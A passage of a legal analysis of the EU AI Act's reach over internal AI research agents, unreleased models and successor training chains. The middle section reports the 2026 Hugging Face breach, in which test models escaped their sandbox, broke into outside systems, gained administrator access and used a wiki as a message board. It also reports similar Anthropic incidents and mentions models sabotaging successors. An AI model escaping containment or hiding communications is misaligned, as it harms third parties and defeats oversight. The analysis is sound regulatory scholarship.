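| Writing ten trillion tokens with A | 10^25 | Yes, including the discarded nine trillion, unless the data is publicly accessible |
| Training A | 5 × 10^25 | No, unless B starts from A's parameters |
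| Testing B for dangerous capabilities | 2 × 10^24 | No |
| Running 2,000 small experiments on training methods | 2 × 10^25 | No, if they help only through lessons people learn |

The company would report 3.1 × 10^26 operations. If B started from A's parameters, the figure would rise to 3.6 × 10^26. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30%, so the synthetic data makes no practical difference. B is about thirty times the threshold however the operations are counted.

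The rule on synthetic data matters more for smaller successors. A model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations would be under the threshold. If the company also spent 3 × 10^24 operations generating private data for it, the total would be 1.1 × 10^25 and the model would fall under the Act's presumption of systemic risk.

The last row of the table depends on whether a human learns from the experiments. The European Commission does not count computing power that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research that leads to a more efficient training technique. That exception made sense when engineers read the results and decided what to change. But the agent may run the 2,000 experiments, pick the best settings and write them into B's training code without anyone reading the results. In that case no human has learned anything, so the exception does not apply,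 and under the general rule the experiments seem to count, which would bring the total to 3.3 × 10^26.

Most cases will be less clear, because an engineer may approve the agent's recommendation after reading a one-page summary. The engineer has learned something, but perhaps not enough for the experiments to have helped "only" through human learning. The annex does not mention the computing power that agents use to read results and write code. A company could argue that this computing power replaces engineers' time, which nobody counts. A regulator could answer that the general rule covers all contributing computing power, whatever it replaces. At OpenAI, people still decide which results to pursue, so a company with a similar division of labour could probably leave most experiments out of its count for now.

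This could become a real gap if agents get much better at finding efficient methods. A company might spend 10^26 operations on experiments and then train a very capable model with only 9 × 10^24. If engineers had applied the lessons from those experiments, the model would stay below the threshold. It could still qualify as a systemic-risk model if its capabilities matched those of the most advanced models, and the Commission could designate it. But the presumption would not apply, and the Commission might have to learn of the model's capabilities some other way.

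### Lifecycle duties and the development exclusion

Article 2(8) excludes development activity on a model before its release, which seems to conflict with the Act's rules on systemic-risk models. Article 55 covers risks from "development", and the Commission treats a model's lifecycle as beginning at pre-training. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* reports that once a model qualifies as a systemic-risk model, the duties apply from the start of its pre-training run. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 114* shows that the legislature expected evaluations "in particular prior to its first placing on the market", when the development exclusion should still apply.

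Because the released model, A, is on the market, Article 2(8) no longer exempts work on it, and the article never exempted A's use as a tool for building something else. The company must therefore assess what A might do to its successor, B, such as sabotaging B's training data or weakening its safety tests, even while B is outside the Act. This duty does not extend to every danger in B. If engineers choose to train B on material about biological weapons, the risk comes from B, not A. If A makes that choice while working as an agent and nobody notices, the risk comes from both.

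The conflict is real for B. Pistillo separates whether the Act covers internal deployment from the duties that a provider of a covered model may have before public release, citing Article 55 and Measures 1.2 and 4.2 of the Code as examples. That distinction is useful, but it does not explain how the Act can cover B before B is on the market.

One way to reconcile the provisions is to treat the duties as starting at release but requiring earlier work. The company would then break the law if it launched B without having evaluated it, documented its training and reduced its risks. Article 2(8) would keep its ordinary meaning. This approach works well for evaluations and documents but badly for cybersecurity, because a company cannot go back and protect parameters that someone stole during training. This reading also cannot account for a notice that is due before training begins.

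The other reading is that Articles 52 and 55 are specific rules that take priority over the general exclusion when a company intends to release a model. This explains the early notice and fits the Commission's guidelines. But Article 2(8) excludes development from the whole Regulation, and its drafters wrote an exception for testing in real-world conditions but none for systemic-risk models.

A court could combine the two by accepting that the notice is due during development, because Article 52 requires this fairly directly, and holding that the other duties on B apply in full only at release. The Commission would probably argue for more duties during development. Companies that have signed the Code have already promised more, since Measure 4.2 covers the decision to continue developing a model. But a voluntary code cannot extend the Act to work that Article 2(8) excludes.

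The choice makes little difference if the company releases B on schedule, because it must do most of the work either way. It matters if the company discovers halfway through training that B is dangerous and abandons it. If the duties start at release, the company never had to assess B's risks or secure its parameters under the Act. If they start with pre-training, it had to do both from the first day, and the AI Office could ask what it did to comply.

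The AI Office may settle such questions with companies before any court does. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those are not enough.

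## A company that runs its research outside the European Union

In the previous case, the company's duties for A all followed from its decision to sell A in the Union. Suppose instead that a company in California has never released A to anyone. The research agent built on A runs on servers in Texas, and only staff in the United States use it. A year later, the company starts selling the successor model, B, in Europe.

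The AI Act clearly covers B once it is on sale in the EU. It is less clear whether the Act also covers the agent or A when all their work took place outside the EU.

### Three connections to the Union

Three provisions of Article 2(1) could connect this research to the Union. Osborne Clarke's comparison shows that the 2026 amendments left all three unchanged.

| Provision | Who is covered | Required connection to the Union | Does it cover models? |
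|---|---|---|---|
| Article 2(1)(a) | Providers, wherever they are based | The provider places a system or model on the Union market, or puts a system into service in the Union | Yes, if the provider places them on the market |
| Article 2(1)(b) | Deployers | The deployer is established or located in the Union | No |
| Article 2(1)(c) | Providers and deployers based outside the Union | Somebody uses the system's output in the Union | No |

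The first provision is an ordinary product rule. According to Recital 21, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, it is meant to let foreign and European providers compete on equal terms. An American company that sells a model in France therefore has the same duties as a French company, wherever it trained the model.

The second provision depends on where the deployer is, and Pistillo points out that it sets no limit on where the system was developed. It also does not expressly require the use to take place in the Union. If the Californian company had a sales branch in Dublin, a regulator could argue that it was a deployer established in the Union, even though only its American staff used the agent. A court would probably not apply the Act to a company's worldwide internal use just because it had a sales office in the Union. The company could largely avoid the question by setting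 up the Dublin office as a separate subsidiary that never uses the agent.

The third provision reaches furthest. Bartylla, in *The Long-Arm Statute of the AI-Act and What to Do With It*, compares it to a long-arm statute, the American term for a law that gives courts power over people in other places. He notes that the provision covers systems but not general-purpose models. The second provision is also worded only for systems. Both are therefore less useful to a regulator concerned about AI research, because the duties on systemic risk apply to models. Either provision could bring the agent under the Act, but not A.

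### An engineer in Dublin uses the agent

If the company gives an engineer in its Dublin office access to the agent, which still runs in Texas, Article 2(1)(b) applies fairly clearly. Pistillo describes a similar case, in which a foreign developer's staff in the Union use a coding agent built overseas, and suggests that the staff themselves could be deployers. The deployer is more likely to be the company or its Irish subsidiary, since employees normally use such tools under their employer's authority, but the Act applies either way.

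If the company has also put the agent into service in the Union, recital 97 supports treating A as placed on the market, because the company built A into the agent. The duties on systemic risk could then apply to A.

The definition of putting into service does not mention servers, and people ordinarily use software where they are sitting. The company could object that nobody is using the agent in the Union because it runs in Texas and edits code stored there, but then any company could avoid the rule on own use by hosting its internal tools abroad. The Commission's Blue Guide, as quoted by Pistillo, refers to first use "within the Union", which answers a possible objection that the agent was first used months earlier in California.

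One employee's access could therefore have large consequences for A. A court might be reluctant to accept that result if the use was accidental, as when an American engineer on holiday in Paris logs in to check an experiment. The definition requires the company to supply the system for use in the Union, and a company that intended the agent only for its American offices has arguably not done so. Its argument would be stronger if it also blocked connections from Union countries.

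### Only the results reach Dublin

The company might instead withdraw the engineer's access and have its American staff send the agent's results to Dublin, where engineers use them to choose settings for their own experiments. Pistillo gives a nearly identical example of how Article 2(1)(c) could apply to internal research.

Recital 22 explains the purpose of Article 2(1)(c). In its example, a business in the Union hires a foreign business, which processes data from the Union on its own high-risk AI system and sends back the output. Without the provision, the European business could benefit from the system while avoiding the rules that would apply if the system were in Europe. To prevent such "circumvention", the recital extends the Act to foreign providers and deployers whose systems produce output "intended to be used in the Union".

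Bartylla calls this arrangement outsourcing and suggests a test for it. Under this test, output is used in the Union if supplying the system itself to the recipient would have counted as placing it on the Union market. In the Dublin case, supplying the agent would more naturally count as putting it into service, but the same reasoning applies, because the company has sent the results to people who could not have used the agent without bringing it under the Act.

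Bartylla considers a different test for what he calls offshoring, where a business abroad uses a system for its own purposes, such as evaluating applicants for a job in the Union. If the system controls a physical environment, he would look at where that environment is. Otherwise, he would follow the territorial limits of any other EU law that covers the activity and similar risks, such as the GDPR. If there is no such law, he would look at where the affected person is. This test is hard to apply to research results, because a report on training settings doesn't control a physical environment and may not affect any particular person. The Dublin engineers use the report in Dublin, on the ordinary meaning of the words.

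The answer is less clear if a person reworks the results first. A scientist in California might read fifty of the agent's reports and send Dublin a two-page memo with her own conclusions. The memo is probably not the agent's output, although a table copied into it from the reports would be.

The company could hardly claim that it did not intend the results for use in the Union, since it sent them there. Bartylla thinks it should be enough that the deployer knows where the output will be used. He would protect providers who take all reasonable steps to keep their systems' output out of the Union, because holding them responsible for what their customers do would be disproportionate. That protection would not help a company that is both provider and deployer.

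Even so, the company would have only the modest duties that apply to an ordinary system. A would remain outside the Act, because recital 22 describes systems that nobody has placed on the market, put into service or used in the Union. The integration rule in recital 97 therefore would not apply, and the company could send all the agent's results to Dublin without placing A on the market.

Article 2(1)(c) would matter more if managers in California used the agent to evaluate the Dublin engineers' performance, because that use is high-risk and affects people in the Union. From December 2027, the rules for high-risk systems could apply to the agent even if nobody in Europe had ever used it.

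### Nothing reaches Europe until the company sells B

In the third variation, the company sends nothing to Europe until it begins selling B there. To bring the agent under the Act, a regulator would have to argue that B, or some of the code that came with it, was the agent's output.

The regulator could point out that the Act's open-ended list of outputs includes "content", which easily covers code. If the company planned from the start to sell B in Europe, it also intended the agent's work to be used there. The regulator could also cite Recital 22 to argue circumvention, and that argument would be strongest if the company had moved its agents from Dublin to Texas to avoid the Act.

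The strength of this argument depends on what the agent produced and where that output was used. The code that managed B's training run and any practice problems the agent wrote for B to learn from were used in Texas. But the agent may also have written software that serves B to customers. If that software runs in a data centre in Frankfurt, the agent's output is being used in the Union.

B's weights, its numerical parameters, are harder to classify as the agent's output because they come from the training run and not directly from the agent. They may also be outside Europe. If the company runs B on its servers in Texas, European customers receive only B's answers, which are B's own output.

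There are also good reasons to reject the argument as applied to the weights, even if the company copies them to Frankfurt. The Act already applies to B because the company sells it in the Union, so European customers do not need Article 2(1)(c) to protect them from B. The argument would also extend the Act to many unrelated tools. If an American studio used an AI agent to build a small AI model for a video game, then sold the game in France, the agent's provider could come under the Act without having dealt with Europe.

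Rejecting the argument would also make "output" mean the same thing here as it does under the better reading of the scientific research exclusion, which does not count a new model as output.

Recital 22 cannot extend Article 2(1)(c) by itself. There is a similar dispute about recital 106. According to MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025), that recital implies that model providers must follow EU copyright rules even if they train their models elsewhere. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* (2024) is sceptical, partly because a recital cannot create duties. Recital 22 has a firmer basis because Article 2(1)(c) extends the Act to output from abroad, but the recital narrows that article by referring to intended use. Bartylla reports that the European Parliament had put the intent condition in an article, and that the condition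 moved to the recital during negotiations.

B's weights probably don't count as output used in the Union, but code that the agent writes and that runs in Europe might. Proving that the code counts would help a regulator little, because it would bring only the agent under the Act.

The Commission's guidelines could also bring A under the Act, because their example of "essential" internal processes does not specify where those processes must take place. A regulator could argue that A's work in Texas was essential for providing B in Europe, and that the company therefore placed A on the Union market.

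This argument is weak, because the Act defines placing on the market as supply for distribution or use on the Union market, and the company uses A only in Texas. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the final guidelines tie every example to that market. The argument would be stronger if A helped to run the service, for instance by checking European customers' messages for misuse, because A would then be doing part of what those customers paid for, even from Texas. A's actual connection to the service, that it helped to build B a year earlier, is much weaker.

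### What a company can achieve by location alone

A company can probably keep both the agent and A outside the Act by keeping the agent, its users and its results outside the Union. It then does not need the scientific research exclusion or the development exclusion, and this holds whatever A's capabilities and however long the agent has been working. This is safer for the company than arguing in Dublin about whether A's work is "essential".

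Running research outside the Union also has drawbacks. Engineers in Dublin or Paris could not use the company's best research tools, and to be entirely safe the company would have to keep the agent's results from them too. A company that wanted researchers in Europe could employ them in London or Zurich, which are outside the Union.

Running its research outside the Union does not exempt the company from a provider's obligations for B, because it becomes B's provider by selling it in Europe. The Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, notes in its guidance *General-purpose AI models* that Article 54(1) also applies to providers from outside the Union, so the company needs a representative there. The company must also document how it developed B and what data it used. If A wrote much of that data, accurate documentation would probably reveal this to the AI Office.

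The company's duties for B also require it to check whether A could have hidden a flaw in B, but not to assess dangers unconnected with B, such as A escaping from the servers in Texas.

The company may be able to delay its duties for B by leaving open whether it will sell B in Europe. The European Commission's FAQ refers to notifying the AI Office about systemic-risk models "to be placed on the EU market". A company that trained B for American customers and decided only later to release it in Europe could argue that no notice was due during training. A question-and-answer paper published with the Code of Practice said the AI Office would clarify providers' duties during development, but Orrick found no significant explanation of them in the guidelines.

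If the agent in Texas instead runs on a model the company already sells in Europe, the lifecycle duties apply to the model wherever the company uses it. Although Article 55 concerns systemic risks "at Union level", those risks can originate anywhere. The duty to maintain adequate cybersecurity also covers the model's physical infrastructure, which would include the data centre in Texas. Fine-tuning a private research version would not avoid these duties, because the Commission would treat it as the same model. To avoid them, the company would need to build the agent on a separately pre-trained model that it had never sold in the Union.

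The Commission can enforce these duties against a company with no staff in Europe. It can restrict a model's access to the EU market and fine the provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The higher of the two is the limit, so a company with worldwide sales of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, however little it earned in Europe.

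## The Hugging Face breach and the Commission's first information requests

The first public dispute over how the AI Act treats an unreleased model began in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack software when the models got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had never meant to release the model most involved.

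The European Commission has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, which found similar incidents in its own tests. By early December the Commission was reportedly preparing formal proceedings against both companies, but it had not ruled on whether the Act covers an unreleased model that escapes from a test.

### What happened

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) explains that the company runs these evaluations to learn what its models can do and to choose safeguards for release. It therefore tested the models with fewer safeguards than its customers' versions have. The test environment was meant to keep the models off the internet, but they got around its controls, largely to look for answers to a very difficult test. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems.

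Andrš quotes OpenAI's technical report as saying that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident". GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model of similar scale, played a smaller part. Agents running on it copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. In its first disclosure, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the research model as "pre-release". A week later, the company clarified that the model was a prototype "never intended for public release" and said it had deactivated the model and cut off researchers' access.

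OpenAI also found gaps in its precautions. It was monitoring the written reasoning of most of the coding agents its staff used, but it had not run those monitors on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. One internal team had noticed an agent gaining forbidden internet access in late May.

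Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs from its own hacking tests and found three incidents, in which models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased internal test model. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner that had left the models with unintended internet access.

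### How the Commission responded

Agence Europe reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had already warned that information requests would become mandatory in August. On 31 July, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect, senior officials commenting on both companies' incidents said that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026).

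The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, each was titled "Simple request for information", and providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Virkkunen confirmed the requests on 29 August.

These first requests are weak evidence that the Commission was investigating the July incidents. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 providers, mainly companies not yet in informal contact with the AI Office. Some of the questions concerned copyright and transparency. As of mid-September, the Commission had not said whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, although some commentators assumed they were.

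By October the link was much clearer. On 9 October the AI Act's Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, held a special meeting. According to the European Commission, the panel discussed incidents in which developers lost control of models, whether people can still monitor new models, and self-improving AI. Virkkunen told the panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one topic was whether those models run in environments they cannot break out of.

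On 14 October Virkkunen said in Dublin that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. She did not name any company, but Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients the same day. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises that report, adds that the companies had volunteered documents that the AI Office judged insufficient.

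The Commission asked both companies for more information in November. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises the questions, which a Commission spokesperson described to the news outlet Rapporteur. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where these had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

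On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers. This had not changed by 6 December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### What the Commission can do, and to whom

A request for information is the mildest of the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

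| Provision | Power |
|---|---|
| Article 91 | Request documents and information |
| Article 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it |
| Article 93 | Require a provider to comply or reduce risks; restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it |
| Article 101 | Fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Cornelißen points out that the Commission can also fine a provider for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, or for refusing access to a model. Before ordering measures under Article 93, the Commission normally holds a structured dialogue, in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

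As Stan notes, these powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU. OpenAI and Anthropic both do, so the Commission could question them without first deciding whether the Act covers their unreleased models. A company that had never offered a model in the EU could refuse to answer on the grounds that it was not a provider.

The Commission's strongest measures are of little use against an internal model, because it cannot withdraw or recall a model that nobody outside the company has. It could order the company to reduce the risks of its internal tests, but for an unreleased model it would first have to show that the Act required the company to reduce them. Restricting the company's released models would put far more pressure on it, but the Commission would have to identify a failure connected with those models.

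The Commission has also only been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026, a few weeks after the Hugging Face breach, so a company could argue that a fine for its conduct in July would be retroactive. The Commission would have a safer case if it could show that a failure, such as an incomplete incident report or a risk assessment that ignored internal tests, continued into August.

### Whether the Act covered the research model

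OpenAI has the better argument on its research model. It was evaluating a model it had not placed on the market, and Article 2(8) excludes testing before that point. Its exception for testing in real-world conditions does not fit an accidental escape. Anthropic's models had internet access from the start, but the exception does not fit those tests either, because nobody had planned a test on live systems.

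When Euronews asked about the incidents, Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity" and that its drafters had never envisaged agents escaping during tests. He also thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes.

A Commission official, speaking anonymously to Euronews, agreed in part, saying "We won't enforce in the testing phase." But the official considers the Act enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU. The Commission reportedly compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

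The official's view is hard to find in the Act's text, though it is appealing as policy because the people whose systems an agent breaks into are no better off if it was only being tested. Both events that end the exclusion involve supplying a model or system to somebody, and OpenAI did not supply the research model to Hugging Face. Similarly, a virus that escapes from a laboratory has not been put on sale. When regulators punish the laboratory, they rely on rules that already applied to the work inside it, and Article 2(8) removes that kind of rule for AI research.

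The Commission could argue more narrowly that breaking into another company's servers is not research, testing or development, so the exclusion never covered it. That may well be right, but losing the exclusion would not by itself give OpenAI any duties for the model. Article 2(1) also does not list an effect on the EU market among its connections to the Union. The closest connection it lists is the use of output in the Union, but that rule does not cover models.

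Andrš uses the Hugging Face breach to introduce a different argument, that the Act may cover unreleased models when companies deploy them internally. Andrš argues that this matters most when companies use AI to develop more AI. Even without an escape, if OpenAI's staff in the Union had been using the research model in an agent for everyday work, OpenAI would have put that agent into service, and recital 97 would support treating the model as placed on the market.

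OpenAI's account does not establish those facts. It describes training runs and evaluations, but not employees relying on the model. Researchers evidently had some access, because OpenAI cut it off after the incident, but they may have been studying the model rather than using it as a tool. The account also does not show that any of this work took place in the Union. Andrš's argument is therefore stronger for the research agents that companies use every day than for the model that broke into Hugging Face. The Commission could settle much of this by asking OpenAI who used the model, where, and for what purpose.

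A Chinese legal commentary, Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Andrš. Article 3(63) excludes models used in research before release from its definition of a general-purpose AI model. The commentary concludes that the research model falls outside this definition and also outside the definitions of a provider and of placing on the market. It argues that this is a structural flaw, because the legislature had a finished model in mind, whereas developers now continually improve existing ones, so a model still in development can have all the abilities of a finished one, including dangerous ones.

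OpenAI's clarification that it never intended to release the model makes it harder to argue that the model was on its way to the market and that OpenAI should have been preparing to comply. But the exception in Article 3(63) covers models "before" they are placed on the market, which is an awkward description of a model that will never be released. A court that disliked a permanent exception could use this wording to limit it to models a company might release. Even then, the Commission would have to show that the research model counted as placed on the market.

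### The models that were already on sale

The Commission's case is stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Euronews, lawyers who doubt the Commission's powers emphasise that the incidents happened before the models were on the EU market. But the news site AInauten dates Sol's public release to 9 July, and OpenAI's timeline dates the start of the Hugging Face intrusion to 10 July. If the release included the EU, Sol was on the market there during the breach.

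OpenAI might reply that it was testing a version of Sol with reduced safeguards that no customer could use, but under the Commission's guidelines that version would still be the same model. Testing a released model's hacking skills is also part of complying with Article 55, so it would be strange if the duty to assess and reduce risks did not cover the risks of the test.

Sol's smaller role is a problem for the Commission. If the research model caused nearly all the damage, OpenAI could accept that it had duties for Sol and still deny responsibility under the Act for most of what happened. The Commission could respond by focusing on the cybersecurity duty in Article 55, because the agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says the events did not affect customer data or its products. The Commission could still ask whether the agents could have reached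 the parameters of a model on sale, which is a question about a released model even if an unreleased one gained the access.

The same approach could work for Anthropic. Two of the three models in Faisal's account have commercial names, and the Commission would need to know whether Anthropic was already offering them in the EU when the test runs took place. The Commission would have more difficulty with the third, unreleased model.

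A drawback of this route is that companies may run fewer dangerous tests, or run them only on unreleased models, if they risk a fine whenever a test goes wrong. The Commission could reduce that problem by judging companies on their precautions rather than on whether an escape occurred. OpenAI's decision to leave its monitors off, and its slow response to the warning signs in May, would then matter more than the sophistication of the attack.

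### Whether OpenAI had to report the breach

Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of systemic-risk models to track serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office "without undue delay" and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Commission's published template for these reports makes clear that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains.

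Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of several harms. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes the list:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of obligations under Union law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

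The Hugging Face breach does not clearly fit anything on this list. Nobody died, and Hugging Face contained the intrusion, so any disruption was reversible. OpenAI says the agents obtained limited private data. If that included personal data, the breach might have infringed obligations that protect fundamental rights. The damage to Hugging Face's systems might also count as serious harm to property. DLA Piper notes, however, that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined.

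*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. OpenAI informed both the AI Office and the public.

The duty could miss a later incident in two ways. If only an unreleased model were involved, the company could argue that the incident did not involve a model for which it had duties. If agents took over OpenAI's research cluster but engineers stopped them before they reached anyone else, the AI Office would have good reason to want to know, but the company could say that the incident had led to none of the listed harms. Both gaps matter for AI research, where a flaw that an agent hides in a training run may do no visible harm for months.

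In a second incident, OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. Two days later the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about it. The Next Web reported that, according to Cornelißen, OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when the incident report had arrived, so it is unclear whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay". A company may also report as a precaution, so the filing does not show that OpenAI accepted a legal duty to report.

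American state laws may require even less. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, conclude that the incident-reporting laws of California, New York and Illinois arguably did not cover the Hugging Face breach. They want governments to learn more about the most capable models that companies have not released, whether or not an incident has caused harm.

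### How far the requests commit the Commission

The Commission can ask about internal tests without taking the view that the Act covers every model in them. A provider's answers about an unreleased model may help the Commission judge how the provider protects its released ones. All three topics Virkkunen listed in Dublin fit the Article 55 duties for models on the market. The November question about new models that are harder to monitor could also be about models already on the market.

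The anonymous official's remarks to Euronews went further, implying that an escape can bring a model under the Act even if nobody has released it. Stanciuc reports a somewhat different explanation from Bloomberg's sources, who said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission does not need a new theory of the Act's scope if the sources meant research with a released model, but if they meant research with any model, it would have to explain why Article 2(8) does not apply.

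A formal decision would have to identify which duty the company breached and which model that duty applied to. The Commission could rely only on released models, which would make its decision easier to defend in court. That would leave open the status of OpenAI's research model and of any model a company uses for research and never sells.

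## A chain of internal models, each built by the last

OpenAI could say that it was only testing its research model. A company that uses one unreleased model after another to do its research would have to make the bolder argument that the exclusion continues indefinitely because its research does.

Suppose the company starts selling model A in the Union in January. A research agent built on A works on the next model, B, whose large pre-training run starts the same month. In March the company's engineers in Dublin switch to an agent built on B, although customers cannot buy B until September. That agent works on C, which starts pre-training in June. From October an agent built on C runs the company's research, and the company never sells C. Each model has its own pre-training run and exceeds the threshold for systemic risk.

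### Three readings of the same year

On the narrowest reading, found in Huxiu's commentary on the definitions, the Act covers a model only once the company releases it. On the middle reading, which Pistillo defends with recital 97, the Act also covers a model once the company puts a system containing it into service, even if only its own staff use that system. On the broadest reading, the Act excludes only models built and used solely for science, so it covers a commercial model from the first day of pre-training.

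| From | What happens | Narrowest: release only | Middle: internal use counts | Broadest: all except science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | A goes on sale; B starts pre-training | A inside; B outside | A inside; B outside | A and B inside |
| March | Agent built on B starts work | A inside; B outside | A and B inside | A and B inside |
| June | C starts pre-training | A inside; B and C outside | A and B inside; C outside | All inside |
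| September | B goes on sale | A and B inside; C outside | A and B inside; C outside | All inside |
| October | Agent built on C starts work | A and B inside; C outside | All inside | All inside |

The table covers only the models. On every reading, each agent comes under the Act once the Dublin engineers rely on it.

On the narrowest reading, a model with systemic-risk duties does the research only in January and February (A) and in September (B). A model without those duties does it in the other nine months, and from October this is permanent. The company still has duties for A and B, but neither does the research any more. On the other two readings, a model with duties does the research all year.

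The middle and broadest readings differ only about models in training, which here means B for two months and C for four. The broadest reading is hard to reconcile with Article 2(8), which excludes development whether or not its purpose is scientific. The Commission comes close to the broadest reading when it treats a model's lifecycle as starting at pre-training, but it does so mainly for models that a company intends to sell. For this chain, the serious dispute is between the narrowest and middle readings.

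The research exception in Article 3(63) gives the company a better argument for B, which it is about to sell, than for C, which it will keep. From March to August, B fits the literal wording because the company uses it for research "before" its release.

### The argument that research never ends

Article 2(8) excludes development "prior to" release or use. B was a stage in developing C, and C is a stage in developing D. The company could therefore say that it is continuously developing a line of models, and that C's daily work is part of that development and always comes "prior to" some later release or use. Huxiu's point that developers continually upgrade existing models gives this argument some factual support. If no model is ever finished, there may be no point at which research stops and use begins.

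For this to work, "prior to" has to refer to the research programme as a whole. But a company places a model on the market or puts a system into service, not a research programme. An exclusion tied to the programme could never end, so the words about release and use would have no effect. Recital 25, in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also applies the exclusion to product-oriented research "prior to those systems and models being put into service", where "those" refers to the particular systems and models being researched.

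Treating the programme as one thing would also work against this company, because it released A in January. If A, B and C are a single thing under development, that thing has been on the market since then, and the exclusion ended before anyone used B. To avoid this, the company would have to tell a regulator that A is a separate model while still relying on the single-programme description for C.

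The point about upgrades does not produce an indefinite exclusion either, whether C is described as an upgrade of B or as a separate model. Under the Commission's guidelines, as Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) reads them, an upgrade of B would be a version of a model that has been on sale since September. C is a separate model because it had its own pre-training run, and it was first used in October.

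If the argument fails under Article 2(8), the company can still turn to the exception in Article 3(63). That exception is a better basis for a permanent exclusion because it ends only when the model is released.

The company would have a stronger case if it sold no new models after B and used C to build D, and D to build E, all for internal use. The Commission would find it harder to argue that C's work was essential for a product, and the company's claim to be doing science would be more credible. But research on this scale needs funding. If C earns the money by trading shares or answering customers' questions, C has a purpose besides research. If the money comes from A and B, the Commission still supervises the company as their provider.

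### Whether first use is an identifiable event

This rebuttal assumes that B and C each have a first use. In practice, companies describe gradual adoption, as Anthropic did when it wrote about the growing uptake of its Opus 4.6 snapshots. In the example, one engineer might try B on 3 March, ten might start relying on it on 10 March, and the whole office might get access on 24 March. Lawyers could disagree about which date counts as first use, but the dates span only three weeks, and by June nobody could plausibly say that first use had not happened.

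An agent also needs an account on the computing cluster, permission to change code and a budget of computing time. Somebody has to grant each of these, and doing so normally leaves a dated record.

Anthropic has made a public promise that depends on such a date. For the first 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not apply the model to "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced this in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and calls it an experiment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

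To keep the promise, Anthropic has to know when training ended and when the model first worked on capabilities research. If the company in the example made the same promise and finished training B on 1 March, its agent could start that research on 15 March. An auditor could check the date against the cluster's records.

The date that matters under the Act is when the company puts the agent into service, which may differ from the date in the promise. The promised 14-day wait starts when training ends, so it may not cover snapshots that staff use during late-stage training, and it restricts only capabilities research. If the Dublin engineers relied on B to write customer software on 2 March, the company would have put the agent into service that day, 13 days before it could begin capabilities research.

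Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the wait wholly inadequate because it would add only 84 days over six generations of models. This criticism concerns the wait's length and assumes that Anthropic can tell when the wait starts. Häggström also quotes Amodei's description of self-improvement as a spectrum, from making chips' calculations more efficient to models that build their successors without human help. The spectrum concerns how much of the research AI does. A model has a first day of work however much of the research it does, so the spectrum would not support a company if it argued that the law has no clear line to draw.

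### Splitting, relabelling and constant updates

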